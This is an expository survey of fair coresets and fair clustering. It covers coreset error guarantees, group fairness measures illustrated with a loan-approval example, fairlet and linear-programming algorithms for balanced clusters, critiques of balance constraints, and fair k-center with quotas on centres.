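# Fair coresets and fair clustering: small representative subsets of data and the classifiers trained on them

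## Coresets, protected groups and the measures of fairness

A coreset is a small weighted set of data points that stands in for a much larger dataset. Clustering a few thousand weighted points, or training a classifier on them, can give nearly the same answer as using a million records. Computational geometers developed the idea in the early 2000s for covering and clustering problems, and machine learning researchers later adopted it for training models. Fair clustering is a newer subject that deals with data about people and requires every cluster to contain a set mix of groups, such as men and women. The two subjects meet when somebody wants a small subset of data about people that does not lose or distort a minority, to train a program that helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

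### Reasons for working on a subset

The plainest reason to train on a smaller dataset is that it takes less time and energy. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, trained three image classifiers on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, and on a version with a quarter removed at random. Each pass through the smaller set took 24 to 40% less time and 24 to 33% less energy, depending on the classifier. Smaller datasets also take less space to store and are easier to share, and people without large computers can use them.

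Coresets help more with clustering. Finding the best clustering is computationally hard, so in practice people run heuristics whose results depend on where they start. Feldman (2020) points out in *Introduction to Core-sets* that one can try many more starting points on a coreset in the time a single run on the full data would take. For most coresets, the union of coresets for two halves of a dataset is also a coreset for the whole, so machines that each hold part of the data can compress their parts separately.

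It is much less clear that careful selection saves time over a random draw. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared eleven ways of picking training images and counted the time spent picking against each method's budget. At eight time budgets on each of two datasets, the most accurate classifier always came from random subsets or from training on everything for fewer passes. The elaborate methods first have to scan the whole dataset, which takes about as long for a small subset as for a large one. Wilson and colleagues estimate that if selection takes as long as one full training run, it saves time overall after three or four later runs, compared with training on the full data. Compared with a random subset of the same size, which takes almost no time to draw, it never saves time. Careful selection therefore has to be justified by other benefits,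 such as a bound on the error or the inclusion of a minority that a random draw might miss.

Researchers use the word "coreset" loosely. Liu and Han use "coreset selection" for any method that picks training examples, while Wilson and colleagues reserve "coreset" for subsets with a proven bound on the error. The narrower sense is the useful one for discussing fairness, because one can ask exactly what the bound covers.

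### Weights and clustering costs

A chosen point's weight is the number of original points it represents. Har-Peled and Mazumdar (2003), in *Coresets for k-Means and k-Median Clustering and their Applications*, build a coreset by laying a grid over the data, fine near provisional cluster centres and coarser further out. They keep one point in every occupied cell and weight it by the number of points in the cell, so a point of weight 37 counts as 37 points at the same location.

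Methods that sample at random set weights differently. If a method makes m draws and picks point x with probability q(x) each time, x gets the weight 1/(m·q(x)), so points that are more likely to be picked get smaller weights. For example, if a method makes 100 draws from 1,000 equally likely points, each drawn point gets a weight of 10.

Clustering algorithms look for k centres that lie close to the data, and the three standard problems differ in how they add up the distances. Write P for the data, C for a set of k centres, d(p, C) for the distance from point p to its nearest centre, and w(p) for the weight of p, which is 1 for every point of the original data:

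- k-means: cost(P, C) = Σₚ w(p) · d(p, C)²
- k-median: cost(P, C) = Σₚ w(p) · d(p, C)
- k-center: cost(P, C) = maxₚ d(p, C)

The choice of clustering objective matters to a small group whose points lie far from the rest of the data. Under k-median, the group contributes to the cost in proportion to its size and its distance from the nearest center. Because k-means squares distances, it gives distant points more influence. Under k-center, a single remote point can determine the cost, and weights have no effect.

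### The coreset guarantee

Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, state the definition in a form that covers clustering and much else. Take any problem whose cost is a weighted sum over the data points of a non-negative loss. A candidate solution Q may be a set of centres, or the parameters of a logistic regression. A weighted set S is an ε-coreset of P if, for every possible Q,

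(1 − ε) · cost(P, Q) ≤ cost(S, Q) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, Q).

The words "for every possible Q" do most of the work. Nobody knows in advance which solution an algorithm will settle on, so the subset has to price all of them correctly, bad ones included. (A weak coreset, in the terms of Bachem and colleagues, prices only the best solution correctly.)

The best solution on the subset is therefore nearly optimal on the full data. Let Q_S be the best solution on the subset S and Q_P the best on the full data P. The guarantee implies that cost(P, Q_S) is at most cost(S, Q_S)/(1 − ε). Since Q_S is the best solution on S, cost(S, Q_S) is at most cost(S, Q_P), which the guarantee bounds by (1 + ε) · cost(P, Q_P). Combining these bounds, the subset's solution costs at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the optimum on the full data, which is about 22% above the optimum for ε = 0.1.

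A uniform random sample can fail this test badly. Bachem and colleagues give the example of n points on a line, all at 0 except one at 1. With a single centre at 0, the whole k-means cost comes from the lone point, so a sample that misses it has a cost of zero. A random sample of 100 points out of 1,000 misses it nine times in ten. The usual remedy is to estimate each point's sensitivity, which is the largest share of the total cost it could account for under any solution, and to sample points in proportion to it. For k-means, this makes points in small clusters more likely to be sampled.

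The same tilt protects minorities only if they lie apart from the majority in the data. The clustering objective depends on distances, and ethnicity or sex is usually not among the coordinates, so k-means treats two applicants with similar incomes and debts but different ethnicities as near-duplicates. The grid method will put them in one cell and keep one to represent both. A valid coreset may therefore contain nobody from a group that is spread thinly among the majority. The coreset definition also fails for fair clustering, because a quota can send a point to a centre that is not its nearest.

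### A loan example

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loan applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, each marked approved or refused.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Applicants in a proportional subset | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Approved in the subset | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Approval rate in the subset | 50% | 25% | 45% |

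The gap between the groups is 25 percentage points in both the full data and the subset of 100 people. Giving each person in the subset a weight of 10 reproduces every count in the upper half of the table exactly. The subset therefore preserves both the proportions of the groups and the inequality between them. Different weights on the same 100 people could close the gap. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach.

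Even the proportional subset takes some care to obtain. A random draw of 100 contains 5 approved applicants from group B on average, but about one draw in four contains 3 or fewer. A classifier trained on such a draw has very few examples from which to learn what a successful applicant from group B looks like.

### Protected groups and fairness measures

A protected group consists of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples of such attributes. One person belongs to several protected groups. Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data does not make a classifier neutral, since other features often predict it.

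In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y is the true label (1 for approved, 0 for refused) and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. Demographic parity requires the rate of favourable predictions to be the same in every group:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g] = Pr[Ŷ = 1] for every group g.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer, Dudík and colleagues, 2018) uses this form, which works for any number of groups. The software library Fairlearn reduces it to one number by subtracting the lowest group rate from the highest (Fairlearn, *Common fairness metrics*). The same method measures a dataset if the labels Y replace the predictions Ŷ. For the loan records, this gives the 25 points already computed.

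Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will when there is little training data for one group. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the loan example, a program that copied every past decision would have a gap of 25 percentage points. The parity rule that changes the fewest past decisions approves half of each group, and it still contradicts 50 of those decisions.

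Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true label:

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y] for every group g and for y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and G is the protected group.

Equalized odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among applicants who merit approval, and also among those who do not. Fairlearn computes the gap between groups in each case and reports the larger one. A classifier that perfectly copies the lender's decisions has a gap of zero on this measure.

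So the same classifier scores 25 points on the first measure and 0 on the second, and which result to trust depends on the labels. Hardt and colleagues have in mind labels that record an outcome the bank does not decide, such as whether a borrower defaults. In the loan example, the label is the lender's own past decision. If the lender refused creditworthy people from group B, equalized odds treats those refusals as correct, and a classifier that repeats them passes. Fairlearn's guide gives the same warning about historical bias and suggests demographic parity where the data are known to be skewed. But demographic parity does not use the labels, so it also ignores any accurate information they contain about merit.

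Worst-group accuracy is a simpler measure, and leaves approval rates aside:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of Pr[Ŷ = Y | G = g].

Measured accuracy can depend on how finely the groups are drawn. Suppose a program judges 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. It decides every group A case correctly and refuses everyone in group B, where the record shows 150 refusals and 50 approvals. Its accuracy is 95% overall and 75% on group B. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits each group by label, and under that split the program's accuracy is 0% on the 50 group B applicants whom the record shows as approved.

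Real classifiers produce gaps of this kind too. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, using a dataset where 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. Test accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. On the training photographs the same network was at least 99.9% accurate in every combination, so the failure appeared only on new photographs. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on a shift in the data, with groups defined by race and income, one of which held about 1% of the people. Ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on average and 8% in the worst group.

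### Four uses of the word "fair"

Authors who write about fair coresets do not all mean the same thing. Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler (2019), in *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means*, want a summary on which one can compute clusterings with a balanced mix of groups in each cluster. Xiong and colleagues want a subset in which approval rates barely differ between groups. Others count how many people from each group end up among the chosen points, or look only at the classifier that comes out at the end. For the 1,000 applicants, these come to four questions:

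1. When an algorithm divides the applicants into clusters, does group B's share of every cluster lie between a lower bound α and an upper bound β, say 15% and 25%?
2. Do the 100 chosen applicants include enough people from group B, whether "enough" means 20, in proportion, or 50, in equal numbers?
3. Once the weights are counted, is the approval rate in the subset the same for both groups?
4. When a classifier trained on the subset meets new applicants from the full population, does it satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, and how accurate is it on the group where it does worst?

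Only the last of these concerns decisions about new applicants. The other three describe the data before training, and a subset can do well on one and badly on another. Xiong and colleagues thought it unclear whether training a classifier on representatives chosen by fair clustering improves its accuracy or reduces its discrimination, because the representatives may be distributed quite differently from the original data.

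## Balancing groups inside every cluster

Fair clustering grew out of the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a rule that never mentions race or sex can still count as discriminatory if its results differ greatly between groups. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) applied this idea to clustering. It addressed a common practice in machine learning, in which analysts cluster their data and then add each person's cluster number to the record as a new feature. If one cluster contains only women, a later model can infer a person's sex from the cluster number, even after the analysts have deleted the sex column.

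### Balance, and bounds for each group

Chierichetti and colleagues consider two groups, red and blue, and measure the mix in a set of points Y by its balance:

balance(Y) = min(red points / blue points, blue points / red points).

The balance is 1 when the groups have equal numbers and 0 when one of them is absent. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. For the 1,000 loan applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, the balance of the full data is 0.25. No clustering can have a higher balance, because if every cluster had more than one member of B for every four of A, the whole dataset would too.

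Balance is a single number and compares only two groups. Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018), in *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, and Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, independently replaced it with a lower bound α and an upper bound β on each group's share. A cluster C is fair if, for every group g,

α_g · |C| ≤ |C ∩ g| ≤ β_g · |C|,

where |C| is the number of people in the cluster and |C ∩ g| is the number of them who belong to g. For two groups, a balance of at least t means that both shares lie between t/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + t), so a balance of 0.5 allows shares between one third and two thirds. Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters. Bera and colleagues, and several later authors, use α for the upper bound and β for the lower, while Bercea and colleagues write ℓ and u.

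Bera and colleagues set the bounds on a group's share of each cluster using its share of the full data, r, and a slack δ. The lower bound is r · (1 − δ) and the upper bound is r/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.2, which they borrow from the "80% rule" used in US employment cases, group B makes up 20% of the data and must make up between 16% and 25% of every cluster.

In the model of Bercea and colleagues, each person belongs to exactly one group. Bera and colleagues let groups overlap and write Δ for the largest number of groups that one person belongs to. Overlap matters in practice because balancing one attribute can leave another unbalanced. When Bera and colleagues balanced a bank's clients by marital status alone, the clusters were badly unbalanced between people who had defaulted on credit and people who had not. In US census data, balancing by race also balanced the sexes, but balancing by sex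 left the races unbalanced.

### Why a point may leave its nearest centre

Two red points lie at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and two blue points lie at 10 and 11. With two clusters and centres chosen from the points, ordinary k-center produces {0, 1} and {10, 11}. The largest distance from a point to its centre is 1, but both clusters have a balance of 0 because each contains only one colour. If every cluster must contain equal numbers of red and blue points, an optimal clustering pairs 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, and the largest distance rises to 10. If the red points are the centres, the blue point at 10 is assigned to the centre at 0, although the centre at 1 is nearer.

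In ordinary clustering a list of centres settles everything, since each point goes to the closest one. Under group bounds the algorithm must also decide who goes where, and that decision is hard in its own right. Bercea and colleagues prove that even with the centres already fixed, it is NP-hard to find a fair k-center assignment guaranteed to cost less than three times the best one. (No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.)

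### Fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues get around the difficulty by balancing first and clustering afterwards. A fairlet is a minimal set of nearby points that already has the required mix. For the loan applicants, with the mix of the full data, each fairlet consists of one person from group B and four from group A. The method then runs as follows:

1. Split the 1,000 applicants into 200 fairlets, keeping the members of each close together.
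2. Let one member of each fairlet represent it, for example the one from group B.
3. Run any ordinary clustering algorithm on the 200 representatives. (For k-median, count each of them five times.)
4. Put every applicant in the cluster of their representative.

The main step is splitting the points into fairlets. With equal numbers of red and blue points, each fairlet is a red point matched with a blue one. For k-center, the algorithm minimizes the longest distance between matched points. It picks a threshold τ, ignores all pairs further apart than τ, and checks whether the remaining pairs allow a complete matching. A binary search over the distances in the data finds the smallest τ that works. For k-median, the algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total distance.

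For a balance of 1/t, where t is a whole number above 1, a fairlet has one point of one colour, its hub, and between 1 and t points of the other colour. Chierichetti and colleagues find fairlets with a minimum-cost flow, a standard method for routing goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each blue point sends between 1 and t units to red points, and each red point receives between 1 and t units. A link has cost 1 if its ends lie within τ of each other and cannot be used otherwise. In a minimum-cost solution, the links form separate stars, each with a hub, because any link between two points that both had other partners could be removed, which would lower the cost and still leave every point with a partner.

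Clusters made of whole fairlets are balanced because the fairlets are. Suppose every fairlet F satisfies α_g · |F| ≤ |F ∩ g| ≤ β_g · |F| for every group g, and a cluster C consists of whole fairlets. Fairlets are disjoint, so summing the inequalities over the fairlets in C gives α_g · |C| ≤ |C ∩ g| ≤ β_g · |C|. The argument works for any number of groups, whether or not they overlap, and wherever the fairlets lie. Most of the later algorithms also rely on it.

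**What the detour costs for k-center.** Let OPT be the cost of the best balanced clustering. Take a point x with representative y, and let c be the centre that the algorithm gives to y. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, c) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, c).

The first distance, from a point to its hub, is at most 2 · OPT. Each cluster in the best balanced clustering splits into fairlets, and any two members of a cluster are at most 2 · OPT apart, since each lies within OPT of the centre. Some split of the data therefore puts every point within 2 · OPT of its hub, and the search over τ finds one at least as good. The second distance, from a hub to its centre, is also at most 2 · OPT. The hubs are data points, so each lies within OPT of one of the k centres of the best balanced clustering. A greedy algorithm that keeps adding the point farthest from the centres chosen so far keeps the largest distance within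 twice the best possible, here 2 · OPT. The total is at most 4 · OPT, which gives an approximation ratio of 4.

Chierichetti and colleagues state an approximation ratio of 3 for equal numbers of red and blue points, but their proof assumes that matched partners are at most OPT apart, which is not always true. For example, a single cluster might have to cover two red points at −1, two blue points at 1, and one point of each colour at 0. The best centre is at 0, so OPT is 1. The two red points at −1 cannot both be matched to the blue point at 0, so at least one has a partner at distance 2. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) obtains the ratio of 3 by letting any data point represent a pair. The optimal centre is within OPT of both partners even when they are 2 · OPT apart, so a third point can represent them.

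For k-median, the guarantee gets worse as the groups become less equal in size. With t members of A for each member of B, Chierichetti and colleagues give a ratio of t + 1 + √3 + ε, which is about 6.7 when t is 4. They also prove that finding the best fairlets is NP-hard for t of 3 or more, so part of the difficulty comes from the balance requirement itself.

### The measured price of balance

Chierichetti and colleagues tested the method on samples from three public datasets. They balanced 1,000 diabetes patients by sex, 1,000 clients of a Portuguese bank by marital status, and 600 people from the 1994 US census by sex. They ran both k-center and k-median and required a balance of at least 0.5. In four of the six cases, ordinary clustering had a balance of 0 once the number of clusters grew large. On the bank data, ordinary k-median produced three clusters that each contained only one group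 from k = 12 onwards.

The fair clusterings stayed balanced but had higher costs than the ordinary ones. As k rose, their cost levelled off at the cost of the fairlets. The cost of ordinary clustering falls with every extra centre, reaching zero when each point is its own centre. The cost of a fair clustering cannot fall below the cost of joining each point to one from the other group. The price of balance, meaning the fair cost divided by the ordinary cost, therefore tends to rise with the number of clusters. It has no upper limit, because moving the blue points in the four-point example further from the red ones can make it arbitrarily large.

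### Choosing centres first, then assigning people

Bera and colleagues turn the order round. They run any ordinary clustering algorithm, keep its centres, and then reassign the people so that every cluster meets the bounds. The reassignment is a linear program, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Let x(p, s) be the fraction of person p that goes to centre s. The program minimises the total of x(p, s) · d(p, s), with squared distances for k-means, subject to two conditions:

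- each person's fractions add up to 1;
- for every centre s and group g, the total of x(p, s) over the members of g lies between α_g and β_g times the total over everybody.

For 1,000 applicants and 10 centres this means 10,000 unknowns.

One might worry that centres chosen without regard to the groups would be useless for a fair clustering. Bera and colleagues show that they are good enough. Take the best fair clustering and move each of its clusters, whole, to the nearest of the ordinary centres. Clusters that land on the same centre merge, and the merged cluster meets the bounds by the adding-up argument. Now take a person v whose centre in the best fair clustering is f\*, and whose ordinary centre is f. Call the new centre f′. Since f′ is the ordinary centre nearest to f\*,

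d(v, f′) ≤ d(v, f\*) + d(f\*, f′) ≤ d(v, f\*) + d(f\*, f) ≤ 2 · d(v, f\*) + d(v, f).

Summed over all points, the new cost is at most twice the best fair cost plus the cost of the ordinary clustering. If the ordinary algorithm has an approximation ratio of ρ, the total is at most (ρ + 2) times the best fair cost. For k-means, Bera and colleagues prove this for the square root of the sum of squared distances, so the ratio for the usual k-means cost is (2 + √ρ)², which is 9 even when the ordinary clustering is optimal.

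The linear program may send 0.6 of a person to one centre and 0.4 to another. To assign each person to a single centre, the algorithm keeps the assignments of everyone the program has placed entirely at one centre, solves a smaller program for the rest, and drops a constraint once only a few undecided people remain in it. The result may violate the bounds, but in every cluster each group's count misses its bound by at most 4Δ + 3 people, where Δ is the largest number of groups any one person belongs to, or by at most 3 if the groups do not overlap. For applicants sorted by sex and ethnicity, Δ is 2 and the limit is 11, which is about 1% of a cluster of 1,000 but more than a third of a cluster of 30. A fast algorithm may be unable to avoid some violation, because deciding whether any whole-person assignment to given centres meets the bounds exactly is NP-hard.

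In practice the misses were smaller, at most about 3 people across three datasets, slacks from 0.01 to 0.5 and 2 to 10 clusters, with Δ = 2. Ordinary k-means missed the bounds by up to 773 people on the census data at a slack of 0.2. For up to 10 clusters, the k-means objective was at most 15% higher for the fair clusterings than for the ordinary ones. It was at most 6% higher on a credit card dataset where the ordinary clusters were very unbalanced. Apparently the ordinary centres were already well placed on that dataset, and only the assignment of points to clusters needed to change.

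Bercea and colleagues also start from an ordinary clustering, but first solve a larger linear program that chooses centres as well. For groups that do not overlap, their method keeps each group's count in each cluster within one person of its count in a fractional fair solution. Their approximation ratios are 3 for k-center, 4.675 for k-median and 62.856 for k-means. Their motivating example is a city that must assign children to schools with an even mix of boys and girls. The schools are already built, so the city needs a method that can restore balance around fixed centres.

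### Larger datasets

The original fairlet algorithm compares red and blue points pair by pair, so its running time grows at least with the square of the number of points. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) replaces this step with one whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. It lays a randomly shifted grid over the data and repeatedly divides each occupied cell into smaller ones until the cells hold single points or are tiny. This produces a tree in which two points count as close if they share a small cell. Working from the top of the tree down, the algorithm removes as few points as possible from each cell so that every smaller cell inside has the required balance and the removed points are balanced among themselves. It groups the removed points into fairlets and moves on to the smaller cells. Most fairlets therefore consist of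 near neighbours, and only the leftover points are matched with points further away.

The method handles two groups in any ratio, such as 9 to 10, but its proven approximation ratio for k-median is poor. The bound for the fairlets grows with the number of features and the logarithm of the number of points, and it contains the eighth powers of the two numbers in the group ratio. For a ratio of 1 to 4, that factor alone is over 65,000. The measured costs below look quite different. They are for k-median with 20 clusters and a balance of 0.5, on 1,000 bank clients and 600 census records.

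| Method | Cost, bank | Cost, census |
|---|---|---|
| Chierichetti and colleagues | 5.55 × 10⁵ | 36.5 × 10⁶ |
| Backurs and colleagues | 6.03 × 10⁵ | 24.1 × 10⁶ |
| Bera and colleagues | 2.43 × 10⁵ | 4.24 × 10⁶ |

The fast fairlets gave a clustering cost 9% higher than the original fairlets on one dataset and a third lower on the other. Reassignment by linear program gave a cost 2 to 9 times lower than either, probably because fairlet algorithms group points into small sets before choosing the centres. The comparison is somewhat imprecise. Bera and colleagues took the fairlet results from the paper by Backurs and colleagues, so the samples may differ. Their own clusters may also miss the bounds by a person or two, which matters when 600 people are split into 20 clusters.

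Linear programs also slow down as the data grow. On a laptop, Bera and colleagues needed 4 seconds for 10,000 people and three clusters, and just under 30 minutes for 500,000. *KFC* (Harb and Lam, 2020) shrinks the program for k-center. Its algorithm guesses a radius, then sorts people by the combination of groups they belong to and the set of centres within that radius. People who match on both are interchangeable, so the program only has to set how many of each kind go to each centre. Its size then depends on the number of centres and on Γ, the number of distinct combinations of groups in the data, and hardly on the number of people. The algorithm has an approximation ratio of 3. It assigns individuals at random in the proportions that the program sets, so the group bounds hold on average but not in every run. One can also shrink the data beforehand with a coreset that respects the group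 bounds.

### The state of the problem in 2026

The best known ratio for fair k-means, the most widely used form of clustering, now matches a lower bound. *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with ratio 2ρ + 1 + ε, where ρ is again the ratio of an ordinary k-means algorithm and ε can be made arbitrarily small by allowing more running time. When the number of features is fixed and the number of people grows, ordinary k-means can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, so ρ is nearly 1 and the fair ratio is nearly 3. Under the same conditions, the method of Bera and colleagues has a ratio of 9, and the best earlier method for general groups had a ratio of 5.

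The algorithm starts with far more candidate centres than k and solves the fair assignment program on them. This gives many small clusters, or fragments, each within the bounds, with a total objective little above the optimum. The algorithm then replaces each fragment by its mean, groups the means into k clusters with ordinary k-means, and merges the fragments in each group. By the adding-up argument, the merged clusters stay within the bounds. Earlier work of this kind had a worse ratio because the program can split a person between several fragments whose means all lie to one side. The person's average position then drifts from their true one, possibly in the wrong direction. Cheng and colleagues add a penalty for this drift to the objective, and lower the total with a series of linear programs until no mixture with another fair solution would improve it much. This reduces the bound on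 the final objective from 1 + 4ρ to 1 + 2ρ times the optimum, plus ε.

They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3 unless P = NP, which almost no computer scientist believes. This holds even for points on a line, where ordinary k-means is easy to solve exactly, and when the algorithm may split people between clusters. So the factor of 3 comes entirely from the group bounds. The result applies to the worst case. On samples of real data, Bera and colleagues had already come within 15% of a lower bound on the optimal cost. The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues meets the group bounds exactly only if it may split people. Assigning each person to a single cluster brings back a violation of at most 2 people for groups that do not overlap and 4Δ + 3 for groups that do.

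The proof requires only that a constraint that holds for two clusters also holds when they are merged. The same approximation ratio therefore applies to other rules of this kind, such as requiring at least one mentor for every three trainees in each project team or limiting the average income in each cluster.

Some users want exact proportions, but real data rarely allow them. Arutyunova and colleagues give the example of 999 red and 1,001 blue points. These numbers have no common factor, so only the whole dataset has exactly this ratio, and requiring exact proportions permits just one cluster. In their method, the user sets a target ratio such as 1:1, and the algorithm drops surplus points from the larger groups, never from the smallest, choosing them so that the fairlets stay tight. For k-center, the approximation ratio is 4 if the target has the form 1 : t₂ : … : tₘ, and 14 in general.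 On 385 test sets taken from four datasets, this method gave lower objective values than dropping the surplus at random and then using the original fairlet method.

One suggested way to set the target automatically is to divide each group's size by that of the smallest group and round down. With groups of 100 and 201 people, the target is 1:2 and one person is left out. But with groups of 201 and 1,000, the target is 1:4 and 196 people are left out. That may be acceptable when an analyst wants a summary of the data, but not when a city is assigning children to schools.

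| Method | Groups | Ratio | How well the bounds hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chierichetti and colleagues | two | k-center 4, k-median t + 1 + √3 + ε | exactly |
| Backurs and colleagues | two | k-median, grows with log n | exactly |
| Bercea and colleagues | several, no overlap | k-center 3, k-median 4.675, k-means 62.856 | within 1 person |
| Bera and colleagues | overlapping | ρ + 2; k-means (2 + √ρ)² | within 4Δ + 3, or 3 without overlap |
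| Harb and Lam | overlapping | k-center 3 | on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | overlapping | k-means 2ρ + 1 + ε | exactly if people can be split; otherwise within 4Δ + 3, or 2 without overlap |
| Arutyunova and colleagues | several, no overlap | k-center 4, or 14 in general | exactly, after dropping people |

### Whether balanced clusters benefit anyone

All of these results take the group bounds as given and show how to meet them with the least loss in clustering quality. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, question the bounds themselves. They assume that a person's welfare depends on the distance to their centre and on what the cluster brings them, such as a good school or an advertisement for a well-paid job. Suppose red and blue families live in separate parts of a city. Balancing the schools by colour then forces most children of both colours to travel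 a long way. If the distances are large enough, both groups end up worse off than with schools that ignored colour, even though the clustering meets the bounds and so counts as fair.

An example city with two regions illustrates the trade-off between short journeys and balanced clusters. A person's welfare is 3r minus the distance to the centre, plus 3r times the balance of the cluster, where r is a unit of distance. The two groups live 7r apart in one region and close together in the other. Each group's average welfare is at most 2r if every cluster is balanced, at most 2r if balance is ignored, and at least 3r if clusters are balanced only in the region where the groups live close together. Bera and colleagues let a user loosen the balance bounds, but this does not reproduce the third solution because their bounds are the same for every cluster. The result depends on how much people value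 mixed clusters relative to short journeys. If they valued mixing enough, balancing every cluster would be best.

The burden can also fall on one group. Dickerson and colleagues give an example of two balanced clusterings with nearly equal cost, one of which assigns the red points to distant clusters and the other the blue points. Papers on fair clustering usually report the total increase in cost but almost never the increase for each group, which would take one more column in a table. Without it, a reader cannot tell which kind of solution an algorithm has found.

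The objection has answers, some of them in the same paper. When clusters carry different benefits, bounds on group shares keep a group from being shut out of the good ones. A mixed school may also be worth having for its own sake. Another option is to drop group shares and look at distances directly. *Fair clustering via equitable group representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) minimises the average clustering cost of whichever group fares worst. That protects a group from long distances, but Dickerson and colleagues show that it can leave all the desirable clusters to one group. They would rather maximise the welfare of the worse-off group, counting both distance and outcome, which requires somebody to write down what people in a given application want. I find this the most useful part of the critique because it identifies what the other approaches leave out. As a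 model, they point to work by Abbasi and others in 2023 on unequal access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina, where distance to the centre has an obvious meaning.

Distances to cluster centres also matter in machine learning, where they don't represent travel. Analysts often treat points far from their centre as errors or anomalies. After a fair clustering, such points may instead be people assigned to a farther centre to meet the bounds, and they may come mostly from one group. Analysts also commonly fit a separate simple model to each cluster, assuming that its members are alike. Dickerson and colleagues illustrate a case where this works perfectly on ordinary clusters but fails on balanced ones, because each balanced cluster combines people for whom different rules hold. They add that fairness at one step of a pipeline does not generally carry over to the next.

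Their complaint about the evidence is harder to answer. Most experiments use a few old public datasets, and few authors explain why anyone would cluster those data or how many clusters the data contain. The original fairlet experiments, for example, used diabetes records. Differences between the sexes may be just what a doctor needs to see in those records, and balanced clusters would hide them.

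A centre far from the people in its cluster represents them poorly in a small subset of the data. In the four-point example, both balanced clusters can have a red centre. Without a separate quota on the centres, the subset could consist of those two points, with no blue point and nothing from the part of the line where the blue points lie.

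## Balancing groups among the chosen representatives

Balanced centres and balanced clusters do not imply each other. If the red points in the previous example are men and the blue points are women, two balanced clusters can both have male centres. If the centres are instead the man at 0 and the woman at 10, and each person joins the nearer centre, the centres are balanced but the clusters are {0, 1}, all men, and {10, 11}, all women.

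A rule about the centres is usually a quota. For each group g, exactly k_g of the k centres must belong to g, and the numbers k_g add up to k. People can still go to their nearest centre, so the difficult assignment step of the previous section disappears. In the example, the quota doesn't increase the largest distance, which stays at 1.

### Fair k-center

*Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) is motivated by image search. Google Images had returned a higher proportion of men for the query "CEO" than there is among real CEOs. If 70% of CEOs are men, the user can request three women in a page of ten pictures to match that proportion, or request five instead. The task is to choose centres that meet these quotas while minimizing the largest distance from any data point to its nearest centre.

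For two groups, A and B, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick k centres by the greedy farthest-point rule, ignoring the groups.
2. If A has too many centres, replace an A centre with a member of B from the same cluster. Repeat until A meets its quota or no such swap remains.
3. If A still has too many, the clusters with A centres now contain nobody from B. Run the greedy rule again on those clusters alone, picking k_A new centres and keeping the B centres fixed.
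4. Fill any places left in B's quota with arbitrary members of B.

The result has an approximation ratio of 5. Let r be the largest distance in the best solution that meets the quotas. Step 1 leaves everyone within 2r of a centre. A swap moves a centre by at most 2r, so after step 2 everyone is within 4r. Step 3 can increase distances only for people in the all-A clusters. If the best solution assigns such a person to a centre c in B, then after step 2 c lies in a cluster with a B centre at most 4r away, so the person is within r + 4r = 5r of that centre. The best solution assigns everyone else in the all-A clusters to at most k_A centres in A, so they fall into at most k_A sets whose members are at most 2r apart. If step 3 picks one person from each set, all of them are within 2r of a centre. Otherwise it picks someone who was already within 5r of a centre, and because the greedy rule always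 takes the farthest person, everyone else was within 5r too.

With three or more groups, a direct swap may not exist, so the algorithm may have to replace an A centre with a member of B, and a B centre elsewhere with a member of C. The proven ratio becomes 3 · 2^(m−1) − 1 for m groups, which is 11 for three groups and 47 for five. Kleindessner and colleagues found no instance where the algorithm's ratio is worse than 8, and on simulated data with a known optimum the ratio never exceeded 2.6, even with 20 groups.

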